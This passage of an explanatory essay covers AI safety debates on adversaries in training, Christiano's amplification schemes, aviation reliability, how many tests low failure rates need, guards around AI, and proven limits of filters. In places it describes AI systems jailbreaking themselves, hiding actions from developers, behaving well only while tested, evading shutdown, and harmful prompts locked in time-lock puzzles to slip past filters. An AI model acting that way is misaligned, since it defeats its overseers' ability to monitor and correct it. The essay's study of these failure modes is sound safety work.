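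Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid building powerful adversaries, and sees this as most of the problem. He argued that an AI must think hard enough to be useful without searching in directions that lead to disaster, and that the margin between the two is very small. He also said that Yudkowsky wouldn't want a safety plan to assume that avoiding adversaries is easy, even if he suspected it was. Like Soares, Bensinger holds that any powerful search for solutions can lead to disaster, and that a hostile AI is only one likely result.

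Shah said this helped him understand MIRI's position, and he amended his summary of the debate. He agreed that a plan with fewer assumptions is better, all else being equal, but he thought such a plan would take far more time and effort, which the world might not have. Delay could itself do harm if advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity.

By the end of the exchange, neither was proposing to fight a superintelligence, but they still disagreed about how often ordinary, careful training would produce an adversary. The value of safety checks depends heavily on the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described a plan that combines such training with checks. Developers would train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, audit it for misalignment at several points, and correct the problems they found. The plan's stated aim is that, even without further breakthroughs,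 developers could remove almost all the risk of unwittingly giving misaligned AIs of roughly human-expert ability the chance to cause severe harm.

Suppose that an audit catches 90% of misaligned models and never rejects a good one, and that a company keeps training new models until one passes. If half of all training runs produce a misaligned model, the chance that the model which passes is misaligned is

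(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If only 1% of runs go wrong, the chance that a model that passes the audit is misaligned falls to about 0.1%. If 99% go wrong, it rises to about 91%. The same audit would satisfy someone with Shah's expectations but be almost worthless to someone with Yudkowsky's. The calculation assumes that the audit keeps its 90% detection rate. If developers use its findings to retrain the model, they may train it to pass the audit without making it aligned, which is the selection effect Shah described.

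### Whether training works against its designers

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, objected to comparing alignment with computer security. His 2023 essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* answers a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky said AI would almost certainly end humanity. Pope saw no reason to think intuitions from computer security would predict which alignment research is difficult or valuable. Most fields are unlike computer security, and he thought machine learning was stranger than most.

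His examples are changes that ought to ruin a neural network but don't. A network passes its data through a stack of layers, and engineers can often swap two neighbouring layers with little loss of performance. They can train copies of a model on separate tasks, then add together the changes in the copies' internal numbers to get one model that is good at several of the tasks. They can sometimes join part of one network to part of another.

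Ordinary security software usually breaks under such treatment. For example, a well-designed login system adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. If a programmer swaps these two steps, the salt becomes nearly useless. If a program switches from one cipher to another halfway through encrypting a message, the result is usually gibberish.

These examples are good evidence that neural networks tolerate many changes, but not that they tolerate changes designed to break them. A classifier labeled Carlini's cat picture as guacamole after an alteration too slight for people to notice, though it would have tolerated a good deal of random noise. The research non-profit FAR.AI stated in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack. Pope's comparison therefore supports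 optimism about a network's reliability more than about its security.

Pope also made an argument that does not depend on how robust networks are. In computer security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and switch to the attacks that still work. Training has no such opponent, and Pope wrote in the comments that the laws governing it are not "thinking back". He argued that a method that gives AIs good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because the mathematics of training will not change to defeat it.

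Whether 99% is close enough depends on how many times people use the method and how bad one failure would be. If a hundred developers each used it once, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a method that works 99.99% of the time, the chance would be about 99%. Pope's argument is a reason to think developers could raise reliability from 99% to 99.99% by steady work, as aircraft engineers might, without an attacker undoing each improvement.

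People jailbreak chatbots all the time, which is an obvious objection to this view. Pope did not deny it, but he pointed out that the attacks come from users. He wrote that ChatGPT "isn't trying to jailbreak itself" and doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards the odd inputs that would make it misbehave. When he asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 about such inputs, both answered in favour of avoiding them.

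Pope compared this to human morality. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could probably make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone is bad. A decent person tries to stay away from torturers, and Pope thought an AI could likewise have good values without being able to withstand every possible input, as long as it tried to avoid the inputs that would corrupt it. This answers the worry about an AI's own aims but not the worry about misuse, because a terrorist who jailbreaks a model gets the same help regardless of the model's values.

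Readers also questioned whether the answer would still hold for AIs that pursue goals over long periods. If a safeguard blocks an effective way to reach a goal, an AI agent might have a reason to jailbreak itself. Developers would fix the cases they noticed, but the fixes would favour agents that hid what they were doing. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) adds that an AI's own long chains of reasoning are likely to take it far outside the situations it met in training, so unusual inputs would arise without a user supplying them.

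Pope agreed that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would reason about how to get around its developers' safeguards, and that security reasoning would then be appropriate. But he argued that an AI cannot interfere with research done before it is built. He also thought that large pretrained models already tend to draw sensible general lessons from limited examples. Another reader answered that training may be neutral, but it still searches possible programs for one that scores well on the training examples. Whether the resulting AI is an adversary therefore depends on the scoring rule and examples that developers choose. This reader thought that most choices would not produce a safe AI, so developers need a security mindset when making them.

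Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution that Soares uses to argue that training produces unintended aims. Training directly adjusts the network whose values matter. Evolution instead shaped genes, which set up a brain that learns and a system of rewards, and each person then acquired values from experience. People like ice cream, for example, because eating it triggers rewards for sugar and fat, which make them seek it out again. Pope concluded from this example that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions, though he conceded that this is difficult when they use a learned scoring system whose exact behaviour they do not know.

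That concession matters because a learned scoring system is another neural network and is likely to have adversarial inputs too. Training may find and reinforce them, as with the faulty grader, so it can optimise against the scoring system in a part of AI development that Pope considers free of adversaries. One defence of his view is that a model trained with a flawed scoring system can still behave well if the feedback it received was good enough. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

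Pope ended his argument about security with an analogy to parenting. He thought a security mindset would be a terrible way to teach children good values, and he made up a guide to provably ensuring that children have exactly the goals their parents intend. A reader who lived with three small children replied that he should look into childproofing. Parents lock up the bleach because toddlers explore, but they also teach kindness without treating the toddler as an enemy.

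### What working security engineers ask for

People who work in computer security seldom demand perfect protection. They try to make attacks difficult enough that most attackers give up, and they add protection over time. Even RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the unproven assumption that large numbers are hard to factor. Some AI safety researchers conclude that their field should also improve steadily, and that going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe is very valuable even if no layer of protection is perfect.

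This is a fair description of most security work, but cryptographers made great progress by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions, even though their proofs cover only part of a system. Making attacks more expensive also works well against attackers who have a limited budget and something better to do. It is less reassuring if a single successful attack would be irreversible, although it could still make that attack less likely.

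A different objection from security practice concerns evidence. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer lc, takes its title from a rude hackers' slogan. The slogan tells anyone who claims to have found a flaw to produce a proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration, or go away. ("Wordcelism" is slang for relying on clever talk.)

lc thinks security experts are rewarded for predicting trouble. If they warn of an attack that never comes, people forget the warning, but if they dismiss one that does come, people remember. Alarming predictions also make their own profession look more important. And plausible attacks are easy to invent. Newcomers to the field are often surprised by how many of their ideas almost work, because they haven't allowed for defenders who thought of the same ideas first. lc's main example is Rowhammer,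 in which an attacker reads certain rows of a computer's memory over and over until bits flip in the rows next to them. It got a lot of attention, but lc says that small technical details, some of them chosen by careful engineers at cloud companies, usually stop it from working in practice. Borrowing a term from chess, lc calls the fear of such unreal attacks "seeing ghosts".

To show what a demonstration adds, lc invented two conversations with the programmer of fingerd, a network service that a computer worm exploited in 1988. In the first, a guest at a party warns that the programming language C makes it easy to write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. He guesses that an attacker could overwrite the program's own instructions, so the two agree to make those instructions read-only. This doesn't stop the real attack, and the one he imagined is normally impossible anyway.

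In the second conversation, the programmer asks for a demonstration, and the guest spends eight weeks making one. His sample program sets aside 64 bytes for a password but never checks the password's length. It also stores, 800 bytes after the end of that space, the four-byte address of the instruction it should go to next. By sending 64 + 800 + 4 = 868 bytes, the guest can replace that address with his own and make the program run commands hidden in his message. Now that they understand the attack, they can choose a relevant defence and stop the computer from running anything stored in that part of its memory.

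lc admits that this defence would eventually fail too, because attackers learned to build their commands from fragments of the program's own code. He thinks both characters should have changed the language or its compiler so that such memory errors could not happen at all. That is the kind of solution Yudkowsky's fictional expert recommends, since it removes an assumption instead of blocking one attack. The guest's vague warning was also correct in both conversations. The story therefore supports demonstrations as a way to find out what a danger is like, but it gives no reason to ignore dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet.

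One reader pointed out that nobody wants a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested a gentler rule that people who have only arguments must admit they are unsure. Smaller demonstrations are possible, but researchers often disagree about what they prove. Pope thought this was an important difference from computer security, where it is usually clear whether somebody has broken in.

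He gave the example of "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that arise during training and persist by exploiting flaws in the process. One researcher built an artificial case in which training produced one. About two and a half years later, another made the case more like real machine learning by giving the model more parameters, and the results weakly suggested that this made demons less likely. The first result showed that demons were possible, but neither showed how often they would arise in a large language model.

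### Christiano's attempt to get both properties

In 2016 Christiano proposed a way to improve an AI's reliability and security together, as part of a larger plan for training powerful AIs safely. The plan starts with a weak AI that behaves well. Many copies of it, helped at first by a person, work as a team that is slower but more capable than any one copy. Developers then train a new, faster AI to imitate the team, and repeat the process with copies of the new AI. Christiano hoped that each team could supervise its successor, so that the AIs would keep behaving well as they became more capable.

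An obvious weakness of the plan is that errors compound. If a team makes ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad decision spoils the result, the team fails nearly 10% of the time. If the next team combines ten such results, it fails about 63% of the time, and after a few rounds failure is almost certain.

*Reliability amplification* is meant to bring the failure rate back down. Three copies discuss what to do, each proposes an action, and they all vote on which proposals they approve of. The simplest version is a majority vote on a question with one right answer. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the vote fails when at least two of them do:

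P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, this is 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or about 0.03%, so using three copies raises reliability from 99% to about 99.97%. A second round, with three such groups voting, would reduce the failure rate to less than one in three million.

The independence of the failures does all the work here. The copies have the same internal numbers, so an input that confuses one may confuse them all. The outcome depends on the chance of failure on each particular input:

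| Chance that one copy fails on this input | Chance that a vote of three fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

Voting doesn't help on an input that makes every copy fail, and it makes failure more likely on inputs where each copy is more likely to fail than not. Suppose that one input in a thousand always defeats every copy, and that on the others each copy fails independently 0.9% of the time. A single copy then fails about 1% of the time. A vote of three reduces this to about 0.12%, but no number of voters can reduce it below 0.1%, and an attacker who can find one of the bad inputs will succeed every time.

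Christiano also pointed out that a vote needs some agreement about what a good answer looks like. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the well-behaved copies cannot recognise each other's answers as good, they may have to choose at random and still be wrong 1% of the time. He added that long projects are harder still, because three copies may have three different plans, and a team that follows one copy's plan is in trouble if that copy later fails.

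He also assumed that the voters were about equally capable. A hostile superintelligence in a group with two well-meaning people would probably get its way. If each voter has a 1% chance of being hostile, a group of three has about a 3% chance of including at least one hostile voter, so the group is more dangerous than a single AI when one hostile voter can dominate the discussion.

*Security amplification* deals with the inputs that defeat every copy. Christiano measured an AI's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, and he wanted each round of the process to multiply that difficulty. Ten rounds that each doubled an attacker's work would make it 1,024 times as great, while ten rounds that each added only the original amount would make it eleven times as great, which a determined attacker could manage.

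His proposed method, *meta-execution*, breaks each input into small pieces so that no copy of the AI sees the whole input. He imagined an AI that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy would handle the word "solitaire", another would handle "playing", and others would work out how the words fit together by asking those copies questions. Together, the copies could understand the phrase without any one of them reading it. To cause the failure, an attacker would have to create a situation in which the copies were likely to produce the phrase themselves, even though they randomly varied their wording to avoid being steered.

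Christiano hoped to protect AIs from misleading arguments in the same way, by having separate copies check each step. But he saw that a wrong argument might look convincing at every level of checking, and then further rounds would not help. Even if the method worked, it would remove only the weaknesses an AI had picked up from the people it imitated, and the learning process could add new ones.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the wider plan. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (MIRI, 2018), he complained that Christiano's answer to each objection seemed to make some other difficulty worse. He could see no single, concrete version in which all the parts worked together. Christiano later added a note to his account of security amplification, saying that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Years later, a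 reader who searched LessWrong for the two terms found one passing mention in the previous three years. Another reader replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

Parts of the programme survived in other forms. Some engineers now have one language model propose an answer and several copies of a model check it, and they release the answer only if enough checkers approve. In principle, this can make bad answers as rare as the engineers want, but only if the checkers don't all miss the same faults.

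Christiano went on to look for bad inputs more directly, by training an adversary to search for them and penalising the model when it failed. Some inputs are impossible to construct in advance. For example, an AI might behave well until it receives the factors of a huge number that nobody has been able to factor, and then treat them as proof that it is no longer being tested. In a variation called relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe such a situation, and developers try to work out from the model's internals how it would act. Shah cited this in his reply to Pace as a technique that takes advantage of the absence of a powerful adversary. It would let developers penalise a dangerous tendency before any real input had triggered it, but they would need to understand the model well enough to recognise the tendency from only a description of the situation.

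## The case for engineering practice from aviation and other dangerous industries

Shah wanted very low failure rates, but he did not say how low, or how developers would know they had reached them. People who build aircraft, nuclear reactors and spacecraft have worked on both questions for decades. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He worried about an existential catastrophe from AI himself, but he thought most people who shared that worry had rejected those practices. He called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such clever people had ever made.

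In 2022 he said the most important thing anyone could do was to write a specification, a document that states what a system must do and within what limits. He pictured hundreds of pages describing how an AI should behave and how much error is tolerable in each area where people use it. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, quotes both statements and explains why he disagrees.

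OpenAI has applied some of these practices. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) describes the company's hazard analysis of Codex, a model that writes computer code. Hazard analysis is a standard exercise in which engineers look for circumstances that could lead to harm. The analysis of Codex took a lot of work because a human expert had to interpret and classify the model's outputs.

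### How aviation reached seven nines

According to the computer scientist Boaz Barak in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), about one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, which is seven nines of reliability. He uses the figure partly to warn that such reliability can take decades to achieve. Although everyone involved in flying had a strong interest in safety, deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, a pace of one nine every 25 years.

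Barak expects AI to be harder to make safe than aircraft. He compares its progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade, which leaves far less time to learn from mistakes. A general-purpose AI can also go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, whereas an airline can judge its safety largely by whether its planes land safely.

Barak shares Achiam's enthusiasm for specifications, though. Countries run on hundreds of thousands of pages of laws and regulations, with courts to settle the contradictions, and Barak would rather have an AI follow detailed rules than work out for itself what is best for humanity. He thinks the AI should follow the rules precisely where they are clear, and otherwise do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. For high-stakes uses, he wants developers to be able to reach any number of nines of compliance by spending more on safety,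 but he says nobody knows how to do this yet.

Barak also wants an AI to follow its specification when an adversary supplies part of its input. That is a security standard, and aviation's accident rate provides little evidence about how to meet it, because the rate mostly measures how well planes withstand weather, wear and human error.

The accident rate also comes from experience, not from tests before the first flight. Estimating a rate of one in 16 million requires a record of many times 16 million flights, including some crashes. Each crash was a disaster for the people on board, but the industry survived and could investigate and correct the cause. AI developers can learn in the same way from a chatbot's bad medical advice, but not from a disaster on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

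### What engineers know before they trust a design

From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. Some of his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles, and others built a sensor and electronics package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He saw how these teams worked, though he does not claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering.

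The engineers knew exactly what each device had to do, such as measuring some quantity every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. They also knew the conditions it would face, including temperatures, vibrations and any adversaries. From the tolerances of individual components, they built a mathematical model that predicted how well the whole device would perform and what would happen if a part broke. The model usually led them to add spare parts and safety margins.

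The engineers then tested the device in vacuum chambers and centrifuges, under radiation, and in extreme heat and cold. Besides a pass or a fail, each test produced many measurements, which they compared with the model's predictions. Any mismatch could reveal something they had failed to consider. During construction they checked every component and every line of code against the specification.

These methods let people build things that work the first time in conditions they cannot fully test beforehand. No laboratory can reproduce the Sun's outer atmosphere, but the Parker package worked there. The methods do not guarantee success. NASA also had test chambers and a good grasp of the physics when it lost Mars Observer.

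Byrnes thinks the most valuable uses of AI fail the first requirement, knowing what the system should do. He imagines an AI as able as a very capable person, whose owner wants it to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. The owner would want the AI precisely because it could do things the owner could not have specified. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. An AI doing comparable work would perform tasks people cannot yet imagine, by methods that do not yet exist, and too fast for anyone to check each decision.

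Even aircraft engineers find it hard to specify the right behaviour. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have spent long careers showing that critical systems are safe enough to use, report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. Before the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, its designers had not dealt with the danger that one faulty sensor could mislead the plane's automatic controls. This record supports Achiam's view that specifications deserve the most effort, but it also shows that experienced engineers get them wrong even for a machine with a narrow and familiar job.

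Some of Byrnes's readers suggested specifying only what an AI must not do. One pointed out that the law already does this for human founders of companies. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who studies industrial accidents. Her approach starts with the outcomes to avoid and identifies the states of the system in which they could happen. If lightning must never strike a device, engineers treat "outdoors during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, and do not need to specify everything else the device does. An AI company might ensure that a model never has permission to change the software that monitors it. Engineers can check a permission without defining good behaviour. However, a capable AI might cause the same harm from a state that nobody had listed.

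Byrnes expected this suggestion. He argues that an AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, a one-line list saying "Don't do bad things" will work as well as 300 pages. He says nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey either list. Byrnes underrates the 300 pages, because even a conscientious new doctor benefits from a written code of conduct that explains what other people have agreed to count as bad. But Byrnes is right that writing a rule down does not make an AI follow it.

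Another reader, who broadly agreed with Byrnes, explained why his conclusion seems odd to many people at AI companies. Much of their safety work is writing a long specification of how a chatbot should respond when a user asks for a bioweapon, for medical advice or whether it is conscious. They expand the document as the models improve, and a different reader thought it worked fairly well. Someone who expects future AI to resemble today's chatbots will therefore find Achiam's proposal natural, but Byrnes expects the AI that runs companies to be a different kind of system that keeps learning for years.

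Byrnes thinks AI developers must find some way to apply the practices of high-reliability engineering, which he calls the bare minimum for getting a new system to work the first time in a very new situation. A specification for an AI would probably have to describe its motives instead of its actions, but he does not know what it would contain or how engineers would test it. He also doubts that any AI company has the skills, culture or time for such work.

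### How many tests a low failure rate takes

If engineers cannot model how an AI works, they can still run it many times and count the failures. Suppose that it fails on each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n perfect runs, statisticians look for the value of p that would give such a record only a 5% chance:

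(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A thousand runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that an AI fails less than once in 16 million runs, as commercial flights do, testers would need about 3 × 16 million = 48 million runs without a failure. If they saw one failure, they would need about 76 million runs in all.

An AI that only just met the target of one failure in 16 million runs would probably not pass, because it would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 48 million runs. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than once in about 940 million runs, which is nearly 60 times as reliable as the target requires.

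Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft. Aviation authorities wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure among a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

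In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the tests would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

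Engineers can repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the rarer ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to under 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. In some large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

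Littlewood and Strigini also approached the question through Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a person's beliefs. Suppose that someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for T hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further t hours is then

T / (T + t)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure needs to have seen a billion already, or to have another strong reason for confidence.

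A company's record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the eleventh will be safe is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider such estimates optimistic because they assume that the new product is similar to the old ones.

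Confidence can also come from understanding how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Engineers can dismiss this fear without billions of hours of operation, because the core does not contain enough of the right material. There is no comparable argument yet that a large language model is incapable of a particular kind of harm.

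Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, and AI developers can test many copies of a model at once. If a test conversation takes a minute, one copy would need about 91 years to complete 48 million of them, but 10,000 copies would need 80 hours. If each test is instead a month-long project, 10,000 copies would need 400 years to complete the same number. Developers can therefore measure very low failure rates in short conversations, but not in the long, independent work that Byrnes has in mind.

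A person or program also has to judge the test results. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast simulation had eased the shortage of tests but made it more important to ask whether engineers could trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. If an automatic grader overlooks a random tenth of a model's failures, testers can compensate by running about 11% more tests. But more tests will not help if the grader always overlooks one kind of failure, such as a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

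They also corrected readers who thought their earlier paper set a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A nuclear protection system can consist of a few lines of code, which engineers can examine much more thoroughly than the layers of interacting software in air traffic control.

### When the tests do not match the use

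All these calculations assume that the tests resemble later use. Suppose a model passes 48 million tests, which seem to show that it fails less than once in 16 million uses. If one situation in a thousand in real use is of a kind the tests left out, and the model always fails there, then it fails at least once in a thousand uses, which is at least 16,000 times the estimated limit. Repeating the same kind of test would only make the testers more confident in the wrong estimate.

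One of Byrnes's readers proposed starting with narrow tasks, such as ensuring that a single response from a language model withstands certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. The reader acknowledged that this would not solve every problem, but wrote that car engineers make driving safer without solving every problem of road traffic. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car to drive on a warm, dry, indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be 99.99% reliable there and still fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain.

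He calls a system reliable if it consistently does a specific thing in a specific situation, and robust if it keeps working when the situation changes. He accepts that developers may be able to make language models very reliable, but thinks the models are much less robust. His evidence is that they sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations, and that nobody has yet built one that resists every jailbreak.

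This evidence combines distribution shift, such as a car encountering rain, with deliberate attack, such as a person searching for a model's weak points to write a jailbreak. Byrnes's main argument depends only on distribution shift, so it applies even if Shah and Pope are right that a well-trained AI will never work against its makers. Such an AI could still fail in an unfamiliar world because its good behaviour depended on familiar conditions.

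Byrnes does not think gradual progress, on which Shah's optimism depended, will solve this problem. There will still be an enormous difference between a test environment and a world in which millions of fast, brilliant AIs learn from experience, cooperate and invent new technologies. He compares relying on gradual progress to fearing that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. If each test shows only that the atmosphere has not caught fire yet, it is little evidence about the next bomb. But small tests would be useful if physicists could also use the measurements to check a theory of when ignition happens. Byrnes's former colleagues used their small tests this way.

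Barak puts less weight on understanding. He notes that people already control companies and complex software through specifications, regulations and contracts, without fully understanding how they work inside. He also suspects that any simple explanation of what happens inside an AI would be too inaccurate to rely on for safety. But companies consist of people, whose behaviour in new situations is at least somewhat predictable from thousands of years of experience. Developers have no such experience with advanced AI, so without a theory they have little basis for predicting what it will do outside their tests.

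### Whether many copies can check each other

A reader with a background in large distributed computer systems thought Byrnes was wrong to picture a single AI in charge, because a data centre would run a great many AIs. If 99.9% of them behaved well, the task would be to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, and engineers, police forces and other institutions have some experience of doing that. The reader had done this kind of work, raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% or 99.999%.

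Redundancy works well against hardware faults. Engineers can put three computers in separate cases with separate power supplies, so a worn-out part in one has no effect on the others. For software, companies tried having separate teams write programs from the same specification, then using the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the programs failed independently, three that each failed on one input in a million would produce a wrong majority on only about three inputs in a trillion.

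Real programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by saying that some inputs are harder than others for every program.

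Tests may not reveal in time that programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two of the programs would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often. A hundred-year test would probably still show no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the failures were independent.

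Copies of one language model have even more in common than programs by different teams, so this kind of redundancy has the same weakness as Christiano's voting scheme. Models from different companies might share fewer faults, but they learn from much of the same text, and finding out how often they fail together would take a lot of testing.

### Simple guards around complex systems

Bloomfield and Rushby lay out the stages of safety engineering for a system such as an autopilot. Engineers describe the environment, decide what the system must do, look for hazards, and write safety requirements to address them. They then check that those requirements cover every hazard, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished system does what it should. Finally, they present the argument and evidence in an assurance case, which outsiders can challenge before the system enters service.

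A developer of a general-purpose AI cannot describe its environment or list its hazards, because the same model may go into a medical service, a trading program and a children's toy. Verification is also difficult, because nobody knows in detail how a trained model works. Developers therefore test it from the outside, relying on random tests and *red-teaming*, in which people try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these methods "deliver very low confidence". They also say that the safety plans they examined deal with problems mainly by adjusting the model itself, which they liken to letting the fox guard the henhouse.

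They do not think developers can close the gap by working harder at their usual methods. The failure rate people tolerate in an everyday system can be many factors of ten higher than in a critical one. A well-run refinery, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a death from any single source. Reaching the lowest failure rates requires conservative designs and huge spending on assurance. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on large cloud computing systems, said that after about three nines (99.9% reliability), each improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last, including leaving out features that are too complicated to verify and releasing everything more slowly. This reader expected competitors to overtake any company that made those sacrifices.

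Bloomfield and Rushby mainly recommend that engineers not rely on the AI alone. Engineers can pair a component they do not fully understand with a guard, a simpler device that monitors it and steps in when it leaves a safe range. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system needs to measure only a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and it shuts the reactor down if any of them goes outside its limits. Under British nuclear guidelines from around 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism as well.

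A reader of Byrnes's essay proposed a similar guard for AI, a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and has no connection to any network. Engineers can analyse such a switch far more completely than the AI it controls, and they can test it as often as they like. Operators would still have to know when to use it, and it would not stop a copy of the AI running elsewhere. If the AI tried to avoid a shutdown, it might also hide the signs that would prompt operators to use the switch, and their monitoring would then need to meet a security standard.

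Guards work best where checking a result is easier than producing it. An AI that searches for mathematical proofs can be unreliable, as long as a small, trustworthy program checks every proof before anyone uses it. This approach doesn't work for Byrnes's company-running AI, because nobody has a program that can determine whether a new business plan is safe.

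## What can be proved about language models and the systems around them

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a reactor's protection system is a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. Many filters are themselves small language models, since a large one would make every answer slower and more expensive. Researchers have proved some limits on what filters can do. They have also proved that some narrower safeguards work, but only under stated assumptions.

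### What a weak filter must miss

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter with much less computing power than its model cannot catch every attack on every model. The proof depends on cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. Using more computers at once doesn't speed up the opening.

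Suppose that somebody locks a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a minute to open. A model that can spend a minute on its answer can read the request, but a filter that has only a second cannot. Ball and colleagues also prove that the locked request can pass for an ordinary prompt. They start with any source of innocent prompts, as long as it is varied enough. For every such source, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that, for every filter F that runs much faster than the model,

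Pr[F blocks a harmful prompt] ≈ Pr[F blocks an innocent prompt]

The filter's pass rates for innocent prompts and for these harmful prompts differ by an amount that is negligible in the cryptographic sense. A filter that lets through 99% of the innocent prompts will therefore let through about 99% of the harmful ones, and it can block all the harmful ones only by blocking nearly every prompt.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, along with one-way functions like those that protect passwords. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal numbers, although the filter's designers may have tested the model by sending it prompts.

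The words "there is a language model" matter because the theorem may not hold for every model. Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof to look for locked requests and obey them, and they call its behaviour stylised. It almost never misbehaves on innocent prompts, so it would pass a very strict reliability test, but an attacker who knew the method could make it misbehave at will. They think one such model is enough, because a regulator who cannot inspect models needs a filter that works for all of them. A company has the easier task of filtering only its own model, and the theorem does not settle whether a filter for that model exists. Attacks inspired by the theorem have worked on commercial chatbots, though, so it is still relevant to companies.

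A filter might do better by reading the model's answers. Ball and colleagues agree that filtering answers is trivial if harm is easy to recognise, so they consider harm that only shows later. For example, an AI might write a complex plan for cutting costs that subtly steers a business away from certain kinds of customer. They treat harm as the result of a test that takes place in the outside world and may take far longer than the filter can run. For any harmless model, they construct a harmful one of similar speed whose answers no practical filter can tell apart from the original's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They choose the definition of harm as well as the model, so they have proved that some possible kinds of harm would escape every practical filter, but they have not identified a real kind that does.

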